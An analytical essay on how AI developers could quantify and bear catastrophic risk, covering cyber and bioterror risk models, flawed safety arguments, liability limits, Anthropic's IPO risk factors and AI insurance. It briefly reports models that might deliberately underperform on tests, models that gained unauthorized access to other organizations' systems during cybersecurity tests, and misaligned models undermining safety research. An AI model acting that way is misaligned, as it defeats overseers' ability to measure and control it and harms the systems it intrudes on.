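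### From a test score to an expected loss

AI developers test what their models can do, but these tests don't measure the probability of harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, whose output has to be in units of harm and likelihood. Most of them work at SaferAI, a research organization that adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Engineers use that method to trace the chains of events that could end in an accident and to estimate the probability of each event. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to its possible causes, while an event tree starts from an initial failure and works forward.

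Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method. One is ransomware against a small company.
2. Divide each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is itself a chain of stages, and the attacker has to get through all of them.
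3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using past incidents and expert review.
4. Pick tests whose results could indicate how much AI helps. Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tasks and ranked the tasks by difficulty.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. The experts give a best guess, a highest and a lowest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
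6. Have a computer draw values from those ranges again and again and multiply them, which gives a spread of possible yearly losses. This is called Monte Carlo simulation.

A version with invented figures shows what the multiplication does:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group in a year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of getting in | 50% | 60% |
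| Chance of then spreading through the network | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 25% | 30% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected loss a year | $10 million | $32.4 million |

No factor rises by more than 25%, but the expected loss more than triples. This is a good reason to model the whole chain, because a company that looked at each factor separately might conclude that AI made little difference. But errors multiply in the same way. If experts set all six factors 25% too high, the estimated loss is almost four times too high.

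In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best models of October 2025 raised the expected loss. Murray and colleagues used a panel of nine human experts for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the others, they had a language model simulate experts with different backgrounds. When they tried both methods on the ransomware scenario, the human panel's estimate of the increase was in places more than ten times the simulated one. A few enormous losses also pulled the average of the human estimates above the range containing the middle half of the results. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

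Their advice looks right. In two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts thought that clumsy AI tools might hinder attackers, which is at least possible. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowers the average even if AI has no effect. A board that saw only the final figure could wrongly conclude that AI had reduced the risk.

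*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends the same multiplication of stages for biological weapons. Expert judgement is the critical source of the estimates there because, unlike cyberattacks, so few biological attacks have happened. The paper also recommends including people who know biological weapons and biodefence, since biosecurity specialists alone may not be able to judge which attacks are realistic.

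*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates how much AI could raise the chance of a bioterrorist epidemic and how many deaths would result. In its scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also enables them to plan a worrying attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

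If 12,000 deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion, as the same figures imply, the Delphi study's limit of a million deaths for a catastrophe is more than 80 times as high as its financial limit.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Suppose a company's analysts present the board with a careful model that puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of catastrophe if the analysts' argument is sound. The board needs the chance of catastrophe overall, including the possibility that the argument is wrong. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the formula is:

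P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The first part of the sum is 0.99 × 1 in a million, or 0.99 in a million. The second is 0.01 × 1 in 1,000, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the analysts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

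| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Irrelevant | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 101 in a million |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1,001 in a million |

Even if the analysts had arrived at 1 in a billion, the total in the second row would still be about 10 in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It is hard to imagine an argument reliable enough for such a low number to matter.

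A 1% chance of a flaw seems too low for a new kind of argument about a new kind of AI model. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculations 99.9%, the argument has a 98.8% chance of being sound. They cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic.

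Allowing for error nearly always raises an estimate as low as 1 in a million, because the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities, a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. The correction therefore matters most to a company that claims its risk is tiny, and hardly matters for an estimate like the Delphi panel's 21.5%.

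The practical remedy is a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, both fail together only 1 time in 10,000, and the total risk drops to 1.1 in a million. Independence is hard to achieve for AI. A company could argue that its model lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon, and also that its filters would stop anyone who tried. If both arguments rely on the same tests of the model's abilities, an ability the tests miss undermines both.

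### Rough numbers or none

In its essay, MIRI accuses AI developers of leaving out this kind of error. Collman and colleagues reviewed the policies that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published between December 2023 and March 2025, several of which the companies have since replaced. None of the five companies' policies provided for assigning probabilities to anything. The policies dealt with already identified dangers, and mostly treated a model that passed a test as lacking the ability tested. But tests can show only a model's minimum ability, because users may find ways to get more out of it, and a capable model might deliberately underperform.

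Collman and colleagues illustrate the charge with AI systems that are extremely good at persuading people. Anthropic's policy acknowledged the danger but left it out of the company's commitments because, it said, nobody yet understood it well enough. They reply that poor understanding is no reason to treat a risk as small. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the policies addressed the case in which the safety argument is sound but gave no figure for the case in which it is unsound. The charge is hard to answer on this point, because a company that releases a model acts as if the missing figure were acceptably low.

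Collman and colleagues think developers can put numbers on risks even when they know little about them. They want developers to estimate their total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the chance that a test misses something, and to explain how they got each figure. They would accept a guess such as a 5% chance of catastrophe "through pathways we have not anticipated". They argue that even a guess accurate only to a factor of ten is useful, because a company should act very differently at a risk of 20%, 2% or 0.2%.

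The Reflective Altruism blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to such numbers because even a 1% chance of enormous harm is enough to dominate a decision. Anyone can therefore win an argument about priorities by attaching 1% to a frightening claim, without new evidence. The post calls for extensive argument for strong and initially implausible claims instead of "manufactured probabilities". This is a fair criticism of using a guess to prove that a danger is real, and it applies equally to Collman and colleagues' 5%.

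This argument has less force against a company that must decide whether to release a model. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. When doing nothing is also an option, the decision has to rely on rough and contested probabilities. Murray and colleagues add that publishing specific figures lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when one has written "low" and another "moderate".

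Collman and colleagues stress that developers also have a motive to choose a low figure, because an honest high one could frighten investors and attract regulators. A single percentage from the company would therefore mean little without its reasoning and an outside check. A range, such as 0.2% to 2% a year, would be more informative. It is too wide to rank the risk against that of a data breach, but it shows that the company has not met a limit of 1 in 100,000.

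The entry could also state in advance what would change the estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's work on the laboratory trial, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found that AI made people five times more successful. If a company wrote a rule like that beside its estimate before running the next test, a bad result would be harder to explain away.

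## Why does a company's own risk appetite leave out most of the harm?

Even if a board had a reliable probability of catastrophe, it would still have to decide whose losses to count. The standard definitions of risk appetite point to the company's own losses, so harm to outsiders counts only when it costs the company money, for example through a lawsuit, a fine, a new regulation or a lost customer. The hypothetical retailer counts the sales it loses in an outage, but ignores the time shoppers waste unless they stop buying from it.

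A company's own risk appetite can work well for modest harms. If courts make a company pay for all the damage it does, its loss equals the public's, and it has good reason to prevent the damage. That stops being true once the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

### The judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this gap in 1986 under the name "judgment-proof problem". A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders it to pay. Let p be the yearly chance of a catastrophe, L the harm it does and W the company's worth. If the company is liable for everything, its expected loss each year is

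p × min(L, W)

where min means the smaller of the two. Society's expected loss is p × L. Take a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, a company worth $200 billion, and a safeguard that costs $3 billion a year and halves the probability:

| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $1 trillion | $200 billion |
| Expected loss a year at 1% | $10 billion | $2 billion |
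| Expected loss a year at 0.5% | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Saving from the safeguard | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Saving minus the $3 billion cost | $2 billion gain | $2 billion loss |

The safeguard is well worth its cost to society, but a company that looks only at its own losses will turn it down, even if everyone there is careful and judges the odds correctly. On these figures, the company would buy the safeguard only if the company itself were worth at least $600 billion.

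Once L exceeds W, it also stops affecting the company's expected loss. If W is $200 billion, a $200 billion accident and a $10 trillion catastrophe cost the company the same, much as both would fall in the top impact band of a heat map. This can make a harmful design change look prudent. For example, a change might halve a 1% chance of the $200 billion accident but add a 0.1% chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe. The company's expected loss would fall from $2 billion to $1.2 billion, while society's would rise from $2 billion to $11 billion.

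Shavell also pointed out that judgment-proof parties take part in dangerous activities too often. Suppose that releasing the model from the first example, without the safeguard, brings the company $4 billion a year and its customers another $3 billion in benefits. The company comes out $2 billion ahead after its own expected loss, so it releases the model, even though society loses $3 billion a year on average.

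Full liability is a generous assumption. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the company's expected loss would halve again, to $1 billion. A negligence rule gives the company a stronger motive to buy the safeguard, because it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts treated the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it would remove the whole $2 billion of expected liability instead of half. That is still less than the safeguard's $3 billion price, although a company worth more than $300 billion would now buy it.

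A leading developer could realistically be worth $200 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, and the company's stock market listing in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Victims could not count on getting all of that, because Anthropic also has purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic failed, unpaid suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever was left.

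### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus listing "risk factors" that could hurt the investment. The list shows how the company describes its dangers to prospective shareholders, though it isn't a risk appetite statement because it sets no limits. In September 2026, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would handle the end of civilization as a risk factor. Anthropic published its risk factors on October 26.

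Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's list of risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335.

Anthropic's SEC filing includes the risk of human extinction in a carefully worded sentence. Concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by" researchers, regulators and others that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The sentence gives no probability, although Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan (2026),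 in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks the company is playing down the danger to sound as normal as possible.

Other passages are blunter. Anthropic says that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people make chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards "are incomplete". It discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It warns that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, since models do a growing share of that work. Nolan also warns that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that destabilize the world.

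What these dangers have in common is the way Anthropic connects them to the business. Ortutay and EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) give several examples:

| What might happen | How it would hurt shareholders |
|---|---|
| Models improve faster than Anthropic can make them safe | Safety incidents, intervention by regulators, damage to its reputation |
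| A severe incident harms customers and the public | Liability, regulatory costs, lost trust |
| Another developer's AI causes a serious incident | A backlash against the whole industry and sweeping regulation |
| Anthropic delays or withholds a model to test it further | A weaker competitive position, strained relations with customers |

The last row lists extra safety testing alongside the disasters it is meant to prevent. This is consistent, because both can cost shareholders money, and a company that applied the formula above would reason the same way.

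The wording is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders care about, since risk factors exist to tell investors how they might lose money. The company's founders say in the same filing that they started it largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers. But a share price cannot fall below zero, so as a loss on the investment, which is what risk factors describe, human extinction is no worse than bankruptcy.

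Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the company accounts for AI's risks to its shareholders but leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would have to cover, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

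Chakravorti would draw on a register of 103 AI risks, assembled with Oxfam, which ranks them by severity and records who was harmed and whether a remedy is ready. Its examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content. An ordinary risk register does not identify who is harmed. However, this register draws on investigations, court proceedings, media and technical reports, and Chakravorti presents it as a record of people whom AI's failures have already harmed. Like any other count of past events, it omits catastrophes that have not happened, so a Public Risk Statement would need estimates of future harm to cover them.

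SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026 with 38 pages of risk factors. The AI harms described there are milder than those Anthropic describes, but they take the same form. Several authorities were investigating sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools, and SpaceX warned that it might lose access to some markets as a result, Satter, Wang and Dastin report. In a similar passage quoted by PC Gamer, SpaceX says the more permissive modes of xAI's chatbot, Grok, could lead to enforcement actions, litigation, "reputational damage" and a backlash from users or advertisers. Harm to the people in the images counts in this assessment only if it also harms the company.

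OpenAI's version is not available for comparison. The company filed its IPO paperwork confidentially in June (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*) and in September ruled out a 2026 listing (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026).

### Would the owners be ruined too?

One objection is that a catastrophe would also ruin the company's owners, so they have every reason to prevent it. Recent share prices make this objection stronger than it looks in the worked example. The example's $200 billion is roughly what victims might collect, but shareholders can lose the full market value of their shares, even if victims collect none of it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), the listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. If a catastrophe with a 1% yearly chance would make the shares worthless, shareholders'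 expected loss is $15 billion a year. The safeguard would save them $7.5 billion and cost $3 billion, so they should want it.

But a catastrophe that kills many people could do far more than $1 trillion of harm. The Centre for the Governance of AI's bioterrorism estimates imply about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic and equate 12,000 deaths with roughly $100 billion of harm. One epidemic would therefore do nearly $12 trillion of harm, almost eight times what Anthropic's shareholders could lose. Halving a 1% risk of it would be worth about $58 billion a year to society but only $7.5 billion to shareholders, so shareholders would reject any safeguard priced between those two amounts.

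A high market value also makes caution more expensive. If holding a model back for more testing cost Anthropic 0.5% of its value, shareholders would lose $7.5 billion, as much as they would gain from halving the risk for a year. The shares would collapse only if people traced the catastrophe to the company, and investigators might never identify any developer if the attacker used several models or left no record.

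Extinction would kill the owners and everyone they know, a loss that no share price reflects and that must weigh heavily on some of them. But each owner is only one of about eight billion people at risk, and an owner who expects a fortune or a cure for a disease may accept a personal risk that most other people would refuse. Owners who expect a rival to build the same system anyway may also think that holding back would hardly make them safer.

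### Investors who own a bit of everything

Large index funds hold shares in almost every listed company, so they also bear the losses that a developer causes other listed companies. If the $1 trillion catastrophe cost those companies $500 billion after any compensation, on top of the developer's own $200 billion, halving the 1% risk would save investors as a group 0.5% of $700 billion, or $3.5 billion a year. A fund that owns 5% of every company would pay $150 million towards the $3 billion safeguard and save $175 million. The fund should therefore vote for the safeguard, even though a shareholder who owned only the developer would vote against it.

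This narrows the gap for harm that reduces company profits, but a portfolio's value is a poor measure of deaths. American share prices fell by about a third in early 2020 as Covid spread, but had reached a new record by that August, before most of the pandemic's deaths. An index fund would also share in the profits if AI raised productivity across the economy, which gives its investors a reason to favour faster AI development.

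Diversified investors would also need votes to act on their wider interests. At Anthropic, a special share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the general vote.

### What customers and share buyers have punished so far

Reputation gives a company a reason to be careful long before any court does. Ortutay notes that Anthropic seeks business customers by emphasizing safety, so a visible failure could lose it sales within weeks. This incentive probably works best for frequent, visible failures such as leaks, false answers or embarrassing test results. It does little to help a company judge whether the yearly chance of a pandemic is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, because customers cannot tell the difference any better than the company can.

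Part of the penalty for an accident also falls on companies that did not cause it. Anthropic expects an incident at any frontier developer to damage the whole industry's reputation. Careful developers would therefore bear some of the damage from a careless rival's accident, and their own caution would help protect that rival's reputation.

The warnings do not seem to have put off share buyers. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three weeks after the first version, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The final price was $83, and the shares rose on their first day of trading. Nobody knows what they would have sold for without 90 pages of risk factors, and many buyers had surely heard the warnings before. Still, an investor who thought only about money could reasonably ignore the passage on extinction.

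### A company that may count outsiders

The most direct reply is to change whose losses the board considers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh other interests alongside profit. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three things to balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A board with that duty can consider the other $800 billion of harm in the worked example.

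How much it would have to care is easy to work out. The safeguard saves the company $1 billion a year and outsiders $4 billion. If the board values each dollar of harm to outsiders at w dollars of its own, the safeguard is worth buying when

1 + 4w ≥ 3

so w has to be at least 0.5. A board that valued an outsider's dollar at 50 cents would buy the safeguard, and one that valued it at 10 cents would not. Both could say that they had balanced the interests. The cover page does not give a weight, and a risk appetite statement would be a natural place to put one.

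Pressure from investors may reduce the weight Anthropic gives to harm to others. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Competition adds to this pressure. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. But Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic is more willing to pay for safety than it lets investors see. If so, it gives harm to others more weight than the filing's risk factors imply, though outsiders cannot check this.

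### A separate column for harm to outsiders

A register could at least keep the two kinds of loss apart. Each entry would have one column for the company's loss and another for the harm that outsiders bear after any compensation. With invented figures, three entries at an AI developer might look like this:

| Risk | Likelihood in a year | Company's loss | Company's exposure a year | Outsiders' loss | Outsiders' exposure a year |
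|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service outage | 60% | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million | $12 million |
| Catastrophe traced to the company | 1% | $200 billion | $2 billion | $800 billion | $8 billion |
| Attack that nobody traces to the company | 1% | $10 million | $100,000 | $50 billion | $500 million |

The new column changes the assessment of the untraced attack most. In an ordinary register, the attack's exposure would be 1/300 of the outage's, so nobody at the company would have had a reason to bring it to the board. Measured by harm to outsiders, however, the attack is about 40 times larger than the outage.

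Deaths should have their own column rather than a dollar value. Any rate for converting deaths into dollars is contestable, and a board that wanted to cap the yearly chance of killing 1,000 people would need the number of deaths anyway. Rio Tinto's risk standard already treats health and safety separately from business risks. With a separate column, the company could also hold the risk's owner accountable for changes such as a rise in outsiders' exposure from one model to the next.

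The second column would not change who pays. The $3 billion safeguard would still leave the company $2 billion worse off, so the board would need a rule that requires it to act on that column, either a weight like w or a fixed limit. The likelihoods would be as uncertain as before, and the column would add another estimate that is difficult to make.

Companies also have a legal reason to leave the column for outsiders' losses blank. As Chakravorti notes, Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". An internal document that put outsiders' expected losses at $8 billion a year would be much more useful to a plaintiff than those statements if the company then decided not to spend $3 billion. A company's lawyers might well prefer a register without that column, unless regulators required every developer to include it.

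## Can insurance put a price or a limit on the risk?

A board that cannot agree on the likelihood of a catastrophe could ask an insurer for a quote. Insurers estimate risks for a living and lose money when they get them wrong. If an insurer charged $5 million a year for a policy that paid $1 billion after an AI catastrophe, the board would learn that the insurer put the yearly chance at about 0.5% or less. A law requiring every developer to hold such a policy would also make companies pay for some of the harm to outsiders that their accounts leave out.

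AI developers cannot buy much of this kind of cover today. Some of the reasons are temporary, but others come from the nature of the risk.

### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers usually judge whether a risk is insurable by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025), the industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, generative AI failed three criteria, had serious difficulty with five and passed one. That assessment covered everyday problems such as false answers and copyright claims. Catastrophic harm does worse on the four criteria that matter most here.

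An insurer first needs some idea of the probability of a claim. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, a fair premium for $1 billion of cover is $100,000, and if it is 1 in 100, the fair premium is $10 million. Published estimates for AI differ by at least that factor of 100. An insurer with little data can still offer cover by charging for the upper end of the range. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, point out that nuclear insurers priced their risk remarkably accurately by the 1970s with very little data. But AI changes much faster than reactors do. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy.

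The second condition is that losses should be largely independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million through a fault in its AI system. The faults could be unrelated, or the companies could all use the same model, so that a single defect causes losses at all of them at once.

| | Unrelated faults | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims a year | $100 million | $100 million |
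| Claims in a very bad year | $130 million | $10 billion |
| Extra capital the insurer must hold | $30 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 8% | $2.4 million | $792 million |
| Premium per company | About $10,200 | About $89,200 |

If faults were unrelated, claims would exceed $130 million less than once in 500 years. With a shared defect, they would reach $10 billion about once a century. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the premium is almost nine times higher with a shared defect. The shared-defect case is closer to the real market, since three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Insuring the developers themselves is also difficult, because there are too few of them to form a pool.

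Insurers also want the largest possible loss to be limited. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion, and virtually none for larger ones. They estimate American losses, in 2026 dollars, at roughly $150 billion from the September 11 attacks and $20 trillion from Covid. An insurer can always cap its own loss by writing a maximum payment into the policy, but this does not limit the total damage from a disaster.

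The last condition is that cover should not make the customer careless (moral hazard). Insurers usually control this by inspecting customers and requiring safeguards. CSIS considers moral hazard the worst weakness of AI insurance, because underwriters cannot see how a customer uses AI or whether its controls exist. It recommends that governments license independent organizations to check. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS paper. For catastrophes, moral hazard is a minor concern as long as cover is tiny relative to the loss. A developer facing a $200 billion loss is unlikely to take less care because an insurer would pay $300 million of it. Moral hazard would become a serious concern if the state promised to pay for the whole loss.

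Insurance can't put a price on the risk of human extinction because nobody would be left to make a claim. Even a perfectly informed insurer would add nothing to the premium for it.

### What developers can buy

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as quoted by Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The company adds, in EconoTimes' paraphrase, that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

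OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. The figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, and Semafor notes that sources disputed it. OpenAI was also considering setting aside investors' money to insure itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI lawsuits*. Large companies often do this through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive, which CSIS calls "a balance sheet partition", can make sure cash is available after an accident, but the company still bears the loss.

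Insurers are removing AI from ordinary business policies. In 2025, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced templates for excluding generative AI. Its exclusion for general liability policies took effect in January 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and reports that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. The broadest wording, from W.R. Berkley, bars any claim over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers may not use the exclusions they file for, and AIG says it has no current plans to do so.

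Until the exclusions spread, most cover is "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. Even so, silent cover is unreliable for catastrophe planning because insurers can start excluding the risk. After September 11, they rushed to exclude terrorism, and major construction projects stopped because their loans required terrorism cover.

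A few specialists do sell explicit AI policies. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer for failures such as false outputs, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, up to $50 million. These policies are mainly for businesses that build products on AI models or use them. The sums look small beside even the least severe events that count as catastrophic:

| Harm | Size | Share that $50 million covers | Share that $300 million covers |
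|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage at SB 53's threshold | $1 billion | 5% | 30% |
| September 11 attacks | $150 billion | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| The hypothetical catastrophe used earlier | $1 trillion | 0.005% | 0.03% |
| Average AI-enabled epidemic, on the Centre for the Governance of AI's figures | $12 trillion | 0.0004% | 0.0025% |

Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry about insurability will prove exaggerated, and they expect an AI insurance market to develop as the cyber insurance market did. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) draws the same parallel, noting that cyber insurers also began without reliable data and learned as incidents accumulated. Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about ordinary AI losses. Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate, but $5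 billion of cover would be only 0.5% of the losses from a $1 trillion catastrophe.

### Why a policy limit is not a risk appetite

If a developer's risk register shows $300 million of insurance against a catastrophe, that figure is the most the insurer will pay. It probably depends more on what insurers would sell than on anything the board decided, but a director might misread it as how large a catastrophe the company has decided to accept.

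If the $1 trillion catastrophe happens to a company worth $200 billion, the insurer pays $300 million, the company can pay at most $200 billion, and the remaining $799.7 billion falls on victims or the state. If the company had $10 billion of cover instead, the uncompensated part would drop to $790 billion. That would help some victims, but the catastrophe would be just as likely and kill just as many people. An insurer can reduce the likelihood only by making cover depend on better safeguards, and an insurer that risks only $300 million has limited reason to pay for a thorough inspection.

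When a manager insures a risk, they normally enter a lower residual risk in the register. That is roughly fair for the retailer's website outage, where the retailer bears most of the loss. For a catastrophe, the lower figure would be misleading because it would describe only the company's finances.

Developers also transfer risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees paid in the previous twelve months. A company that paid $100,000 for a year's access could recover at most $100,000 from OpenAI for a fault that cost it millions, unless an exception applied, such as the one for copyright claims. The cap doesn't bind outsiders, so they could still sue, but they would face the same shortage of money.

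### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power had a similar insurance problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover reactors at any price that electricity companies could pay, and the companies would not build without cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to 2065. The Act arranges payment for harm to the public in layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
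|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the plant | About $500 million |
| Second | All reactor operators together, after an accident | About $13 billion |
| Third | The federal government | Congress decides |

The amounts are Trout and colleagues' approximations. The law adjusts the second layer for inflation, so it is probably somewhat larger by now.

An accident that did $5 billion of damage would use up the first layer and leave $4.5 billion to be split among roughly a hundred reactors, or about $45 million each. Every operator therefore has a financial reason to care how its competitors run their plants.

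*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Act also caps the industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it. On the figures above, if an accident did $100 billion of damage, victims could not claim $86.5 billion of it from the operators. Congress has promised to consider further compensation in that case but has not guaranteed an amount. The cap thus makes the judgment-proof problem part of the law. The scheme has so far earned the government a modest net revenue, but this is weak evidence that the price is right, because no American accident has come close to reaching the government's layer.

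Europe's version is smaller. The Paris Convention requires at least €700 million from private insurance, at least €500 million from the country concerned and at least €300 million from the member states together, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

Insurance seems to have done more good through inspections than through payments. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators realized how much of their own property was uninsured. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which accredits training, sends experts from one plant to inspect another, and collects reports of incidents. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the operators own jointly, supports the institute and charges better-run plants lower premiums. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents fell sharply, and that nuclear insurers now pass less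 of the risk to reinsurers. Federal regulators also tightened their rules after the accident, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the insurers caused.

The nuclear operators were protecting their own plants. A meltdown destroys an expensive reactor, so an insurer that covers the reactor has a strong reason to prevent meltdowns, which also protects the neighbours. But a terrorist who uses an AI model to make a pathogen does no damage to the model or the data centre. An AI insurer would therefore have the same motive to inspect only if the law made developers liable for harm to the public and required them to insure a large part of it.

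### Compulsory cover and the state as last insurer

Cristian Trout proposed such a law in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for catastrophic incidents, so they would pay even if they had taken reasonable care. The law would cap their liability and require them to insure it. It would also make the developer exclusively liable, so victims could not claim against the many companies that use its model. Insurers would then know whose safeguards to inspect. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has also called for compulsory insurance like that required of nuclear operators.

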